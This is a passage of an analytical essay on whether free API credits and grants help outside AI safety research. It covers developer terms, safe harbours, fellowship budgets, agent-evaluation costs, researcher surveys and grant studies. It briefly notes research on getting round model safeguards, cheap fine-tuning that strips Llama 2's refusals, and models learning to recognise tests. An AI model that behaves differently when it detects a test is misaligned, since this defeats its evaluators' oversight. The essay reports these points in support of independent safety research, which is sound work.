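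If contacts do help applicants get credits, the argument about proven applicants becomes stronger, since people who know staff at an AI company are probably also better at finding other funding. Even if OpenAI refuses a critic credits, the critic can still buy access at list price, so a developer has more control over its critics through its rules and permissions than through credits.

Longpre and colleagues found that developers' terms banned many of the tests that safety researchers want to run, such as attempts to get round a model's safeguards. They knew of cases where OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during research in the public interest. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who had found that its image generator had a "visual plagiarism problem". Because the company gave no refunds, such suspensions could soon cost a user hundreds of dollars.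 Free credits would have covered the loss but not prevented the suspensions.

According to Longpre and colleagues, fear of the rules also pushes researchers towards milder questions. They might study harmless ways to trick a model instead of dangerous ones, or test text instead of more shocking images. Some researchers preferred Meta's Llama models, which they could run on their own computers without risking an account, but tests of Llama can't show how well a closed model's safeguards work.

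They called subsidised credits a useful first step and asked developers for two further promises, which they named safe harbours. The legal one would commit a developer not to sue people who did research in good faith and followed agreed rules for reporting flaws, and the technical one would commit it not to suspend their accounts for that research. Like Harrington and Vermeulen, they wanted outside bodies, such as universities, charities or the National AI Research Resource, to decide who gets access. The University of Michigan had already played a similar role for researchers who wanted data on Meta's social media users. A developer that insisted on choosing the researchers itself could at least publish its criteria, reply by a fixed date, give reasons and allow appeals.

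Before the proposal was published, OpenAI read an early draft and extended its existing safe harbour to "academic model safety research", though Longpre and colleagues thought the scope was still unclear. OpenAI now also publishes a timetable for its researcher grants. Anthropic still doesn't reply individually to applicants it turns down. Public bodies have gained some access too. In April 2026 OpenAI said it had given American and British government institutes a specialised cyber model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to test its abilities and safeguards. These institutes don't depend on OpenAI for funding, but OpenAI still decided to give them access.

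The choice of researcher matters even when a company has already run the same experiment. Another commenter in the discussion that Riggs began would give very little extra charitable money to computing experiments, partly because AI companies already do a lot of them. That is a good reason not to pay for a repeat if the only aim is to learn the result. But Longpre and colleagues noted that outsiders often can't reproduce the results companies report from their own safety tests, and have limited trust in them. An independent repeat can therefore be useful even if it gets the same answer, provided the developer did not pick the researcher because it expected her to agree.

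## Whether the price of access is what holds researchers back

Fellowship budgets are one way to check the claim that access is cheap compared with labour, because the same organisation pays for both and decides how much to spend on each.

### What fellowships budget for people and for computing

Anthropic runs a four-month programme in which fellows do safety research full time. For the groups starting in May and July 2026, it offered a stipend of $3,850 a week, or about $16,700 a month, and roughly $15,000 a month for computing. Fellows mainly work with public APIs and open models, so they can spend the computing money on API use or rented chips. Computing makes up about 47 per cent of the combined cost of stipend and computing. A fellow who spent the whole computing budget would use up the equivalent of a standard $1,000 researcher credit in about two days.

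The split was similar in the pilot, which Anthropic announced in 2024 and for which it planned to take 10 to 15 fellows for six months. The pilot paid fellows $2,100 a week and covered about $10,000 a month in computing, human data and other research costs, which made up slightly more than half of the total.

This programme may not be typical. Anthropic says its own staff pitch the project ideas, which follow its research priorities. These projects may need more computing than an academic's would. The stipend leaves out the mentors' time and the office space, so it understates the cost of labour. Anthropic also sells one of the APIs that fellows can use, so their use of it may cost Anthropic less than the amount budgeted. Anthropic sets aside $15,000, but some fellows may spend much less.

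Other groups nonetheless chose similar or larger shares. Exame's *OpenAI lança programa de bolsas para engenheiros e pesquisadores* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Safety Fellowship offers the same weekly stipend as Anthropic's, up to $15,000 a month for computing, and API credits. Constellation, a research institute in Berkeley, sets the same limit on computing funds for the experimental stream of its Astra Fellowship but pays a lower stipend. MATS, a non-profit that trains safety researchers, gave its summer 2026 fellows a fixed sum for twelve weeks, then announced monthly budgets for its autumn 2026 and winter 2027 groups.

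| Programme | Stipend per month | Computing per month | Computing as a share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Fellows, 2026 | $16,700 | about $15,000 | 47% |
| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | $16,700 | up to $15,000 | up to 47% |
| Astra, experimental stream | $8,400 | up to $15,000 | up to 64% |
| MATS, summer 2026 | $5,400 | $4,300 | 44% |
| MATS, autumn 2026 | $5,000 | $8,000 | 62% |
| MATS, winter 2027, technical | $6,400 | up to $16,000 | up to 71% |
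| MATS, winter 2027, non-technical | $6,400 | up to $8,000 | up to 56% |

MATS also pays for housing, meals and travel, so computing is a smaller share of its total spending on each fellow than of the amounts in the table. But between summer 2026 and winter 2027, the most a technical fellow could spend on computing nearly quadrupled, while the stipend rose by less than a fifth. Average spending on computing may have grown more slowly, since the winter 2027 figure is a maximum.

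Some safety research needs very little computing. Constellation lists no computing budget for Astra's strategy fellows, who get the same stipend as its experimental fellows and $2,000 for travel. But MATS is willing to spend up to $8,000 a month on computing for each of its non-technical fellows, more than it pays them.

For full-time technical work, then, people may no longer cost far more than computing, contrary to what the commenter who dismissed a $10,000 bill assumed. This doesn't strengthen the case for a $1,000 credit, which is small next to either cost.

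### What it costs to test an agent

Budgets may be rising partly because researchers increasingly test agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps, such as reading files, running commands and retrying when something fails. An agent may need dozens of replies to do a single task, compared with one for a simple question, and the provider charges for each.

*AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) collects the costs of many such tests. The table gives the price range for one pass, in which one agent attempts every task once, and the number of passes $1,000 would buy at the highest price.

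| Test | What one pass covers | Cost of one pass | Passes for $1,000 at the highest price |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceAgentBench | 102 science tasks | $0.19 to $77 | 12 |
| TAU-bench Airline | customer service for an airline | $0.31 to $180 | 5 |
| SciCode | 338 scientific coding problems | $0.12 to $625 | 1 |
| GAIA | tasks for a general assistant | $7.80 to $2,829 | about a third of one |
| PaperBench | reproducing 20 research papers | about $9,500 | about a tenth of one |

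The ranges are wide because models differ in price and the software around a model affects how much text the model uses. Spending more doesn't reliably give a better result. On Online Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, one agent cost $1,577 and completed 40 per cent of the tasks, while another cost $171 and completed 42 per cent. A researcher who only needs a capable agent can save a lot by choosing carefully, but one who wants to know whether a particular expensive model is safe has to pay for that model.

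*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) put the median cost of running one agent through eight tests from a public leaderboard at roughly $800 in API fees. At that rate, a $1,000 credit would cover one typical agent, but comparing five would cost about $4,000.

According to *EarlyEval* (2026), one run of SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, costs several hundred dollars, and one run of a version with images can exceed $2,200. A research team may need dozens of runs while developing an agent. At $300 each, two dozen runs would cost $7,200 before the team had a result to publish.

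Repeating tests to measure an agent's reliability also multiplies the cost. Running the same public leaderboard once, with nine models and nine tests, cost about $40,000. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* estimates that running it eight times would cost about $320,000.

*The Price of Progress* (2025) found that although the cost of using models was falling, the cost of running SWE-bench Verified had risen to thousands of dollars for some models. It warned that this burdened small academic groups, especially those that test several models.

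Researchers can sometimes get the same information for less money by running smaller tests. For tests made up of single questions, they can often cut the computing by a factor of 100 to 200 and still rank the models in nearly the same order. For tests of agents, the best methods cut it by a factor of only 2 to 3.5. Smaller tests are also less useful for safety questions about rare failures, because they can rank models correctly and still miss a failure that happens once in several hundred tries.

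Sharing results can also save money. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* points out that AI companies, academics and auditors often pay separately for nearly the same test, then publish only a final score that nobody else can build on. The article promotes a shared format for full records, and stressing the waste helps its case. Still, a funder worried about the price of access might do more good by paying one group to run an expensive test and publish the full records than by giving ten groups credits to repeat it.

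### The same credit for a fellow and for a student

The earlier model compares a project's value with the cost of labour plus access, and the fellowship figures can replace its invented ones. A four-month project by one Anthropic fellow costs about $66,700 in stipend and $60,000 in computing, or $126,700 in all. A $1,000 credit lowers the total by 0.8 per cent, so it changes whether a project is worth doing only if the project's value is between $125,700 and $126,700. Free access to everything in the computing budget would lower the total by 47 per cent and make the difference for any project worth between $66,700 and $126,700.

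If the possible projects are again spread evenly in value from nothing to $200,000, about 1.3 per cent of the projects worth doing with the $1,000 credit would depend on it. With free computing, about 45 per cent would depend on the subsidy, compared with 6 per cent in the earlier example, where computing cost only a quarter as much as labour.

Some grants are big enough to matter at this scale. Thinking Machines Lab, a company that releases open models, announced credits of up to $50,000 for safety research (*Announcing Safety Research Grants*, 2026). The largest grant would cover about 39 per cent of a fellow-sized project, if all the computing could run on the company's service. The company asks for projects that more credits "could" accelerate, which suggests that it expects to speed up some work already under way.

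The model leaves out changes in a project's size. A credit's effect on size depends on how much the fellow already has to spend on computing. Another $1,000 pays for a few more trials if she has $60,000, but if she has nothing, it may pay for the trial run that shows whether the idea works at all.

For an unpaid student, access is the only cash expense. Suppose she has $200 to spare and wins a $1,000 credit. The credit lets her run experiments that cost between $200 and $1,200. She could already pay for cheaper ones herself, and she still can't afford more expensive ones.

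At the prices above, she could run the most expensive version of ScienceAgentBench with her own $77. She would need the credit to run the most expensive version of SciCode, or to run a typical agent on the eight leaderboard tests. Neither her savings nor the credit would pay for running the most expensive agent on GAIA.

If the student spends 200 unpaid hours on the project and could earn $20 an hour elsewhere, she gives up $4,000. Someone who needs that money for rent won't do the project even if the model is free. Credits help people who already have time, and those people may be better off than the poorly funded researchers OpenAI hopes to reach.

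### What researchers say they lack

*Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) examines whether computing power was the binding constraint on AI research, meaning the scarce input that limits output, so that more of anything else adds little. The team, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, surveyed AI researchers in the United States in 2022 and received 410 complete and 123 partial responses. About two-thirds of those who finished the survey worked at universities and most of the rest in companies.

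Ninety per cent of respondents rated specialised knowledge, talent or skills as very or extremely important to the success of their most significant recent project, compared with 52 per cent for large amounts of computing and 51 per cent for unique data. These answers don't show which input was scarce, because a researcher can consider skill essential and already have plenty of it.

Gelles and colleagues also asked what respondents would spend money on first if the budget of their current or latest project doubled. About half would hire researchers, programmers or engineers. About a fifth would buy more or better computing, and a similar share would collect or clean data. Most respondents, then, would not put computing first. But a fifth is a large minority, and a credit programme that could find those researchers would help them where they most want it.

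In the same survey, 43 per cent of respondents had never rejected a project in the previous two years because of insufficient computing, and respondents more often rejected or abandoned projects because they lacked data or researchers. Yet 76 per cent had at least sometimes revised a project because of insufficient computing, and a lack of computing did not differ significantly from a lack of researchers as a reason for revisions. This suggests that extra computing would make many existing projects larger or better but lead to relatively few new ones.

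Heavy users of computing were the exception, as they were more worried about future access and more likely to have changed their plans for lack of computing. Among academics, those who used the most were the most worried. Gelles and colleagues warned that heavy users might also be the most eager to use any new supply, so a programme open to everyone could widen the gap between heavy and light users.

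When asked what the government should provide, 325 respondents chose grant funding and 268 chose computing. More probably chose grants because they are more flexible, just as cash is more flexible than API credits.

This survey is limited as evidence about credits for safety research because it covered AI research in general and took place before ChatGPT and today's agents, when few researchers had large API bills. Gelles and colleagues measured computing mainly in hours of chip use. A safety researcher who pays several thousand dollars to test an agent might answer quite differently now.

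The survey also missed people whom cost had already kept out of the field, because it drew on published authors and people with AI jobs. Even those inside the field may not notice what they have given up if they never consider expensive projects. One respondent wrote, "I'm intentionally choosing the projects where I'm not blocked by these things". *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* similarly describes academics as having become "resigned to doing feasible work" with whatever resources they can get.

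Newer surveys give only part of the answer. *$100K or 100 Days* (2024) reports an April 2024 survey of academics about their computing. Respondents were recruited by word of mouth, on Twitter and through university chat groups. Most were dissatisfied with what their institution provided, and very few used cloud services. Some waited two or three days for a chip, and longer before conference deadlines. The finding cited earlier, that 85 per cent had no cloud budget, probably comes from this survey, so the two shouldn't count as separate evidence.

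Money could buy the computing power these academics lacked, but API credits would solve only some of their problems. Between 70 and 80 per cent used chips for work such as running models, adapting them or training small ones. Credits could replace some of the chip time spent running models, but a researcher who needs to train a model or examine its internals would still have to wait for chips.

*Studying People to Study AI* (2026) looked at research in AI safety and ethics that uses human participants. The main material shortages were time, funding and good participants. Ethics approval caused further delays, and after losing a major grant, one researcher dropped a study of how people interact with AI. Free model use would not have paid the participants or replaced the grant.

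None of these surveys had safety researchers compare the price of API access with their other costs. MATS calls AI safety "talent-constrained", which fits the Georgetown results, but MATS trains people for the field and so has an interest in saying so. Its rising computing budgets suggest that trained people also need more resources than they did a year ago.

### Limits that money doesn't lift

Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported in July 2026 that some outside testers were getting only days to examine a new model before release, down from weeks. Several testers often shared one connection to the model, with a cap on how fast they could use it, and they hit the cap before they could finish a thorough test.

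Free credits wouldn't help a tester who is limited by how fast she can get replies. Suppose she wants to ask 1,000 questions 300 times each, as in the earlier example, for a 95 per cent chance of seeing a rare fault. The shared connection allows 60 replies a minute, split equally among four testers, so her 300,000 replies would take nearly 14 days. If the company gives her five days, she gets 108,000 replies, or 108 per question, and her chance of seeing the fault falls to 66 per cent.

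Axios also found testers who were short of money, because larger tests were becoming too expensive to build. But some of that cost had nothing to do with access to models. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, said a harder cyber test would require his team to bid against governments for details of unpublished software flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000 each.

Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the testing organisation METR, thought that the short deadlines, limited access and expensive tests all arose because the arrangement was voluntary. Companies choose whether to let outsiders test an unreleased model, so testers have to "stay on their good side". He also said that models were learning to recognise tests, which makes it harder to predict how they will behave in normal use, a problem that more trials of the same test wouldn't fix.

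Much safety research also needs access that isn't for sale. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, divided access into five kinds: sending text to a model and collecting its replies, training it further, inspecting its internal workings, changing them, and getting background information such as what data the developer trained it on. Ordinary API credits mostly pay for the first kind.

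A review of 66 safety papers found that only six had used models solely through an API. Thirty-two studied models that the researchers or their organisation had built, 22 used open models, and the remaining six used a mixture. Five of the six API papers were evaluations, which measure what a model does and often need only its replies. All the papers on alignment or on models' internal workings used some other form of access, at least in part.

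These proportions are out of date and probably overstate the use of internal models, because Bucknall and Trager started with papers from five organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and added papers that cited them, up to April 2023. The proportions still fit Harrington and Vermeulen's point that ordinary API access is little help in studying a model's internal workings, and they suggest that credits are most useful for evaluations.

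Bucknall and Trager also interviewed 12 AI researchers. Seven, all based mainly at universities, said that whether they did a project often depended on access. One would have had to drop a study of how further training changes a model's behaviour if there had been no practical way to do that training. Training the largest open models instead was too costly and complicated. With a large enough budget, the researcher might have managed with an open model, so the lack of permission and the lack of money made each other worse.

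Missing information can spoil a study that the researcher could easily afford. Bucknall and Trager describe an author who attributed a model's odd behaviour to the way its developer had trained it, then learned after publication that the developer hadn't trained it that way. The experiment was sound, but the mistake made the explanation useless, and free use of the model wouldn't have revealed it, however extensive.

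One interview does directly support giving researchers credits. A doctoral student developing ways to evaluate models said that without credits from OpenAI "it can get pretty expensive to run these experiments", especially with enough trials for reliable statistics. The work needed only the kind of access that OpenAI already sold, and the student's problem was its price.

Bucknall and Trager recommended that developers build a research API. It would give researchers more information about each model, show the probabilities behind its replies, let them train it further, and offer families of related models. It would also keep old versions available so that others could repeat a study. Only trusted researchers would get the more sensitive features, because details about a powerful model can help others copy or misuse it. Generous funding doesn't remove these limits on access. OpenAI gives its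 safety fellows a stipend, computing power and credits, but no access to its internal systems.

### Data that would settle the question

Anthropic, MATS and Constellation already hold some of the best evidence from their fellowship programmes, and could publish how much of the computing budget each fellow spent. If most technical fellows reach the ceiling and ask for more, price is limiting their work, but if they typically spend $4,000 of a possible $15,000, the limit is something other than price.

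OpenAI could publish how much of each $1,000 credit is left when it expires after twelve months. A large unspent balance would suggest that the grantee lacked time, skill or a workable idea. A fully spent credit is harder to interpret, because researchers use more of a service when it is free, whether or not it improves their research.

A developer could get a clearer answer by approving applicants in the usual way, then randomly giving half of them $1,000 and the other half $5,000. If price is what holds researchers back, the second group should finish more projects, run more trials or test more expensive models. The developer would need to record results separately for students, salaried academics and people at safety organisations, because a large effect on students might not show up in the overall average.

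A funder could test whether researchers need access more than other things by offering successful applicants a choice between $1,000 in credits and $700 in cash to spend on anything their research needs, including their own time. A researcher held back mainly by her API bill would take the credits. One who took the cash would be giving up $300 at face value, either because she needed something else more or because she already had a way to pay for the model.

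Outside testers could usefully record why each test stopped. A tester might have run out of money, hit the usage cap, reached the deadline or needed a permission that the company refused. More credits would help only if she had run out of money.

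## What the outcomes of research grants show

Safety programmes publish figures on the papers and careers of the people they support, but almost nothing about the people they turn down. Governments have funded science for much longer, and economists have used government records to estimate how much difference a grant makes.

### What the programmes report

More than 200 people have taken part in Anthropic's fellowship since early 2025. Anthropic says that over 65 per cent have published work from it, and that over 35 per cent of fellows from past cohorts later joined the company full time. One fellow developed a way to block whole classes of jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) from only a handful of examples. Anthropic calls this method a key component of the protections it applies to models with more dangerous abilities.

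These figures don't show how much the fellowship changed. If 130 of 200 fellows published, and 100 of them would have published safety research in the same period without the programme, it added 30 published researchers. If only 40 would have done so, it added 90. Anthropic selects mainly for the ability to carry out research, and people with that ability tend to publish wherever they are. But Anthropic doesn't require a doctorate, earlier papers or machine learning experience, and a physicist who came to AI through the fellowship would probably not have written a safety paper that year otherwise.

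The hiring figure has the same problem. Some of the fellows who joined Anthropic might otherwise have worked on safety for another organisation, in which case the programme only changed who employed them. Anthropic's staff also suggest the projects, and might have done some of them later without a fellow. Even a good estimate of the fellowship's effect wouldn't show what the computing budget contributed, because fellows also get a stipend and a mentor.

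The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American non-profit, gives researchers computing power rather than access to a company's model. Its cluster has 256 A100 chips, which Nvidia makes for training and running AI models, and staff to help people use them. CAIS lists dozens of supported projects, along with professors at universities such as Berkeley, Stanford and Cambridge, and links to a Google Scholar page with the papers' citation counts. One paper won an outstanding paper award at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Citations and prizes are evidence that the research was good, but they don't show whether it needed the cluster.

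For example, one listed paper showed that a few hundred dollars could make Meta's Llama 2 model refuse almost no harmful requests. The whole study may have cost more, but the researchers could perhaps have rented the chips. A project that had to train many large models would have been much harder to move elsewhere.

According to a September 2025 copy of its page, CAIS accepted new outside applications to its free computing cluster only from researchers with safety grants from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder. These researchers already had some money and could have asked Schmidt Sciences to pay for computing, so the free cluster may have replaced part of a grant. Both organisations can also list any resulting paper as their own success, so adding up the outputs of every safety programme would count it twice.

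None of these programmes appears to have published a survey of what recipients would have done without its support. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) asks applicants to its Challenge Fund, which makes grants of £50,000 to £200,000, for research "that would not otherwise occur without this funding". Every applicant has a reason to say that their project meets this condition, so AISI would need to follow up with rejected applicants to learn how often it was true.

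### What OpenAI's money added to the Alignment Project

AISI has published more about how it selected projects for its larger fund, the Alignment Project, than the developers have about their own selection. The fund began in July 2025 with over £15 million, and the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* also announced up to £5 million in cloud computing credits for applicants from Amazon Web Services. According to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60. By then new donors had added £12 million, bringing the total to £27 million.

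OpenAI gave £5.6 million ($7.5 million) of the new money. It says in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its contribution doesn't influence the selection process and only "increases the number of already-vetted, high-quality projects" that the fund can support. At the average grant of about £450,000, £5.6 million pays for about 12 projects. OpenAI's claim therefore implies that the fund would have supported about 48 projects without its money.

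The timing supports the selection part of the claim. Applications closed on 10 September 2025, and OpenAI's gift became public the following February, so applicants had little reason to write their proposals to please OpenAI. AISI also turned down 41 full proposals, although some may have been too weak to fund even with more money.

It is less certain that the gift added 12 projects to the field. AISI was recruiting donors at the time, and if OpenAI had declined, another donor might have given more. OpenAI might also have spent the $7.5 million on other outside safety research, and some of the 12 teams could have found the money elsewhere. OpenAI's statement is about how many projects this fund can pay for, so it could be accurate even if all 12 would have gone ahead with another funder's money.

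A second round of grants would have made it even harder to estimate what OpenAI's money added, because teams that missed out in the first round could have applied again. In February 2026, AISI and the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* both said a second round would open in the summer. AISI has since said it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants. This makes it more plausible that OpenAI's money paid for additional projects rather than just starting them a few months earlier.

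### The 41 proposals that missed out

The 41 shortlisted proposals that AISI didn't fund can be used to estimate how many of OpenAI's 12 projects would have happened without its money. That money presumably paid for the projects that only just qualified, and the proposals most like them are the ones that were narrowly rejected. If half of those went ahead anyway at about the same size and speed, then about half of OpenAI's projects probably would have too, and its gift added about six.

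AISI could find out, because each of the 41 teams submitted a full plan and a budget. A year or two later, AISI could ask whether each team had done the work, how much of it was done, when, and who paid for it. Comparing the answers with the plans would identify projects that went ahead late or at half the size.

The 60 proposals were probably stronger than the 41 to begin with, which would weaken the comparison. AISI would need to compare proposals just above the cutoff with those just below it, which is possible only if its moderation board kept a ranking.

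That leaves very few projects to compare. Suppose half of the teams in both groups would do their projects without AISI's money. With groups of 60 and 41, chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to 20 percentage points, or about 30 with the 20 proposals on each side of the line. The comparison could still detect a large effect, such as 95 per cent of funded projects going ahead but only 40 per cent of the others. A large effect is plausible for grants of this size, since few teams have £450,000 to spare.

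The unfunded teams had also received part of what the programme offers. According to the timetable from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), each shortlisted applicant spent four weeks improving its proposal with a research sponsor. If an unfunded team then used the improved proposal to win money from another funder, AISI's grants would look less important, even though AISI's advice had helped the team. The comparison would therefore measure the effect of the money but not of the whole programme.

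About 700 applicants failed at the first stage and got no such help. The timetable allowed only a week for that stage, so reviewers probably passed or rejected some proposals wrongly. Chance would then have decided some of the results, which is useful to an evaluator. Comparing the weakest proposals that AISI shortlisted with the strongest that it didn't would give an estimate of the combined effect of the advice and the prospect of a grant.

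### Losing applicants who find other money

Economists have compared applicants who narrowly won funding with those who narrowly missed it at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research. Reviewers score each application, and the NIH mostly funds those with the best scores until the money runs out.

*The impact of research grant funding on scientific productivity* (Jacob and Lefgren, 2011) examines all applications for the NIH's standard research grant from 1980 to 2000. A grant of roughly $1.7 million led to only one additional publication over the next five years, an increase of 7 per cent. This implies that a typical winner published about 15 papers instead of about 14.

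Jacob and Lefgren's explanation is that scientists compete for money from several funders, so many who lose one grant find another. This is displacement on a large scale, and a list of the winners' papers would not show it.

The result measures what happens when one scientist loses one grant and all the other funders are still there. If every funder closed, output would presumably fall much further, so the result doesn't mean that funding for science is nearly useless. The comparison also leaves out whatever other funders achieve with the money they save when a scientist wins the grant, because those papers don't appear in the winner's record. A near-miss study of AI credits would leave out the same kind of work.

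Results from other grant schemes vary. *The Impact of Funding through the RF President's Grants for Young Scientists* compared winners and rejected applicants in medicine in Russia and found no effect on articles, citations or higher dissertations, even after adjusting for how much each person had published before. In the earlier comparison it reviewed with the largest effect, physicists who won grants published an average of six more articles than those who lost. Few of these studies can rule out that the winners were simply better researchers, and the review found no randomised evidence. So it would be unwise to apply the 7 per cent figure from the NIH to safety research.

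### The price of a new topic

Funders of safety research also want to attract people from other subjects. The UK AI Security Institute says in its guidance for the Alignment Project that the work needs researchers from many fields "who may have never considered this topic before". Kyle Myers, an economist at Harvard Business School, has estimated what it costs to get scientists to change subject.

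In *Scientist led or mission oriented*, Myers (2019) studied competitions in which the NIH set aside $2 million to $3 million for a narrow topic, such as brain tumours in children. He compared scientists whose proposals were equally good but who had different chances of winning because of unrelated limits on the NIH's budget. The winners published more than the losers, and their papers were closer to the topic the NIH wanted. Both effects faded after four to five years.

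Myers estimated the price of this change from scientists' decisions about which competitions to enter. A scientist whose past work was far from the topic would have to change her research more, so she should enter only if the money on offer made up for it. He found that a scientist would want roughly $4 million to change her research by 30 per cent, a shift that was common in his data. None of the NIH's usual grants is that large. An early draft, whose abstract appeared in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), used a different measure and put the price of a fairly small change at an extra $1 million a year.

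Whether scientists applied for a grant depended much more on how close the topic was to their existing work than on the size of the prize. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top 1 per cent for closeness raised the chance of applying about 100 times as much as being at the 80th percentile did.

$1,000 in credits is small compared with these sums, and is very unlikely to turn an established biologist into a safety researcher. The established researchers who apply to Anthropic's programme were probably already working on something close to safety. A targeted programme may still be worthwhile. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, found that the NIH's targeted competitions may have more than recovered their extra cost, because they attracted more productive scientists.

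His estimates come from biomedical scientists, who train for many years and often run laboratories built for one kind of work. A doctoral student who hasn't yet chosen a thesis subject would give up much less by changing direction. Someone who studies language models can also switch from studying translation to studying honesty without buying new equipment. If small credits change what people study, they probably do so at the start of a career. A funder could check this by recording how long each applicant has been in their field.

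The Alignment Project's grants are large enough that they might change what established academics work on, but even its recruits from other fields seem to have stayed close to their existing expertise. Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, both economists, are applying the economics of incentives and information to the control of AI systems. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are testing, "at meaningful scale" according to AISI, a training method that Silverstein had already helped to develop. She might have continued with the method without the grant, and the grant's main effect could be to make the tests larger.

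### Free supercomputer time

*Innovation Under Resource Constraints* (Boudou and McKeon, 2024), a working paper on XSEDE, is the closest match to free credits among these studies. XSEDE was an American government programme that gave academics free time on a network of supercomputers until 2022.

A committee of about 60 researchers judged how much computing each project needed, without knowing how much was available. Demand always exceeded supply, so XSEDE's staff cut the recommended amounts with a formula that took into account how much of a project's funding came from the National Science Foundation, but not how promising the project was. Two similar projects could get different shares of what they needed because one team had applied when the machines were busier, so comparing them is nearly as good as comparing projects that were given different shares at random.

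Boudou and McKeon studied 711 grants from 2015 to 2022. The average project received 90 per cent of what the committee recommended and produced 6.4 papers. Raising that share by ten percentage points led to about 15 per cent more papers, or roughly one more per project. By comparison, a $1.7 million NIH grant added about one paper.

The true effect may be smaller. Boudou and McKeon counted only papers that credited XSEDE or that researchers had reported to it. A researcher who got less time might have finished her study on another machine and published it without crediting XSEDE or reporting it, so the count would miss it. She might also have written a different paper that needed no supercomputer. Papers also rose by a larger percentage than computing did, which is surprising. This could be because the last few runs make a study publishable, but the way papers were counted may explain part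 of the difference.

The analysis also left out 230 grants for which Boudou and McKeon could find no paper. It therefore shows what happens when researchers who publish get more computing, but offers little evidence about how computing affects whether researchers publish at all.

Extra time also changed what researchers studied. Those who had ten percentage points more of the time they needed chose topics that were about 5 per cent less common among their colleagues. They covered more topics in each paper, and their most adventurous papers were further from their earlier work. Myers found that it is expensive to move scientists to a topic the funder has chosen, but these researchers changed topics on their own when they had more time. A developer that wants new ideas may therefore get more of them by offering larger credits with few conditions than by offering small credits tied to a list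 of subjects.

The additional papers appeared in journals of about the same standard. They were not cited more on average, and the least-cited paper from each project did worse. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* examined 6,517 papers on large general-purpose models and surveyed 229 of their first authors. It did find a correlation between using more computing and having more citations, but teams with a lot of computing may also have better-known members, more staff and more money. The citations that CAIS's papers receive therefore can't be attributed to its chips.

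### Whether losers can get the same thing elsewhere

Boudou and McKeon suggest that their result differs so much from Jacob and Lefgren's because time on a supercomputer has few substitutes. A scientist who loses an NIH grant can look for money from another funder, which would be just as useful. But many large simulations can't be split between several smaller machines. Researchers whom Boudou and McKeon interviewed, including one who simulates how pollution spreads, said their universities' computers were too small for the work.

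API credits are more like the NIH's money in this respect, because anyone with a payment card can buy the same access at list price, and BlueDot and other funders will pay for it. For a researcher who has a salary and a budget, the 7 per cent is a better guide than the 15 per cent, and the true figure may be even lower because the sum is so small. For a student with no money and no other funder, credits are closer to supercomputer time. Permission to use a restricted model is even closer, because she can't buy it from anyone else.

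Other differences make exact comparisons unreliable. An NIH grant pays for people as well as equipment, so losing one threatens the whole project, while a researcher without credits still has her own time. Biomedical papers can take years, while a safety researcher may post results online within months. XSEDE's users had also used trial runs to show in their applications how much computing they needed. Neither developer's researcher programme is known to require this.

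### A lottery near the cut-off

A developer could directly test whether free access changes what gets done by choosing at random among applicants near the cut-off. Reviewers would score applications as usual, accept the clearly strong ones and reject the clearly weak ones. A lottery would then award credits among the remaining applications, which reviewers can hardly tell apart. This needn't use more credits, because the developer would give out the same number of grants, and it would be no less fair than letting a tired reviewer decide.

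The trial would have to be large enough to detect the effect of the credits. Suppose 30 per cent of the applicants who lose the lottery carry out their proposed study within a year, and credits raise the share to 45 per cent among the winners. The developer would need about 160 applicants in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, and the winners' credits would have a face value of $160,000. If credits raised the share only to 35 per cent, the developer would need nearly 1,400 applicants in each group. Anthropic has enough applicants for this, but it might have to run the lottery for several months to have enough grants. It should draw research groups rather than individuals, because groups can share Anthropic's credits and some losers would otherwise use a colleague's.

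Following up the losers is the hardest part, since they have little reason to answer. In the example, 48 of the 160 losers carry out their study. If all 48 reply to a survey but only half of the other 112 do, the developer will calculate that 46 per cent of the losers went ahead and wrongly conclude that credits made no difference. It could ask people for their consent when they apply and pay them a small fee to reply. It could also search for papers and published code under every applicant's name, which doesn't depend on replies.

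The developer should say in advance which outcomes it will measure. If it tests ten unrelated outcomes and credits affect none of them, the chance that at least one will look significant at the usual 5 per cent level is about 40 per cent (1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40). A developer that waited until afterwards to choose what to report could nearly always find something encouraging.

The main outcome could be whether the applicant completed her proposed study and made the results public within 12 months. Other outcomes could include the date of the first results, the number of models and trials, and whether she was still working on safety after two years. The developer should count all of her safety research, including papers that don't mention the credits, to avoid the main weakness of the XSEDE study. It should also ask unsuccessful applicants who paid for any work they did, to distinguish deadweight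 from displacement. Outside researchers who don't know who won could judge the quality of the papers.

Adding a question to the application form would make later evaluations easier. The form could ask applicants what they will do if they don't get the credits, and tell them that reviewers won't see the answer. The developer could then compare the predictions of applicants who didn't get credits with what they did. If most predictions were right, it could rely on the same question in future years without running another lottery. If most of those who said they would give up went ahead anyway, it would know how far to discount such answers.

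The lottery would measure the effect only for applicants whose proposals rank in the middle. Credits could matter less to the strongest applicants because they may have more ways to pay. A developer is unlikely to refuse these applicants at random, but it could delay credits for some of them. OpenAI reviews applications every quarter, so it could give half of its top applicants credits at once and the other half three months later. If the second group started and published as early as the first, its members must have found another way to pay or had something else to do first.

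## Whether free access leads to more software being fixed

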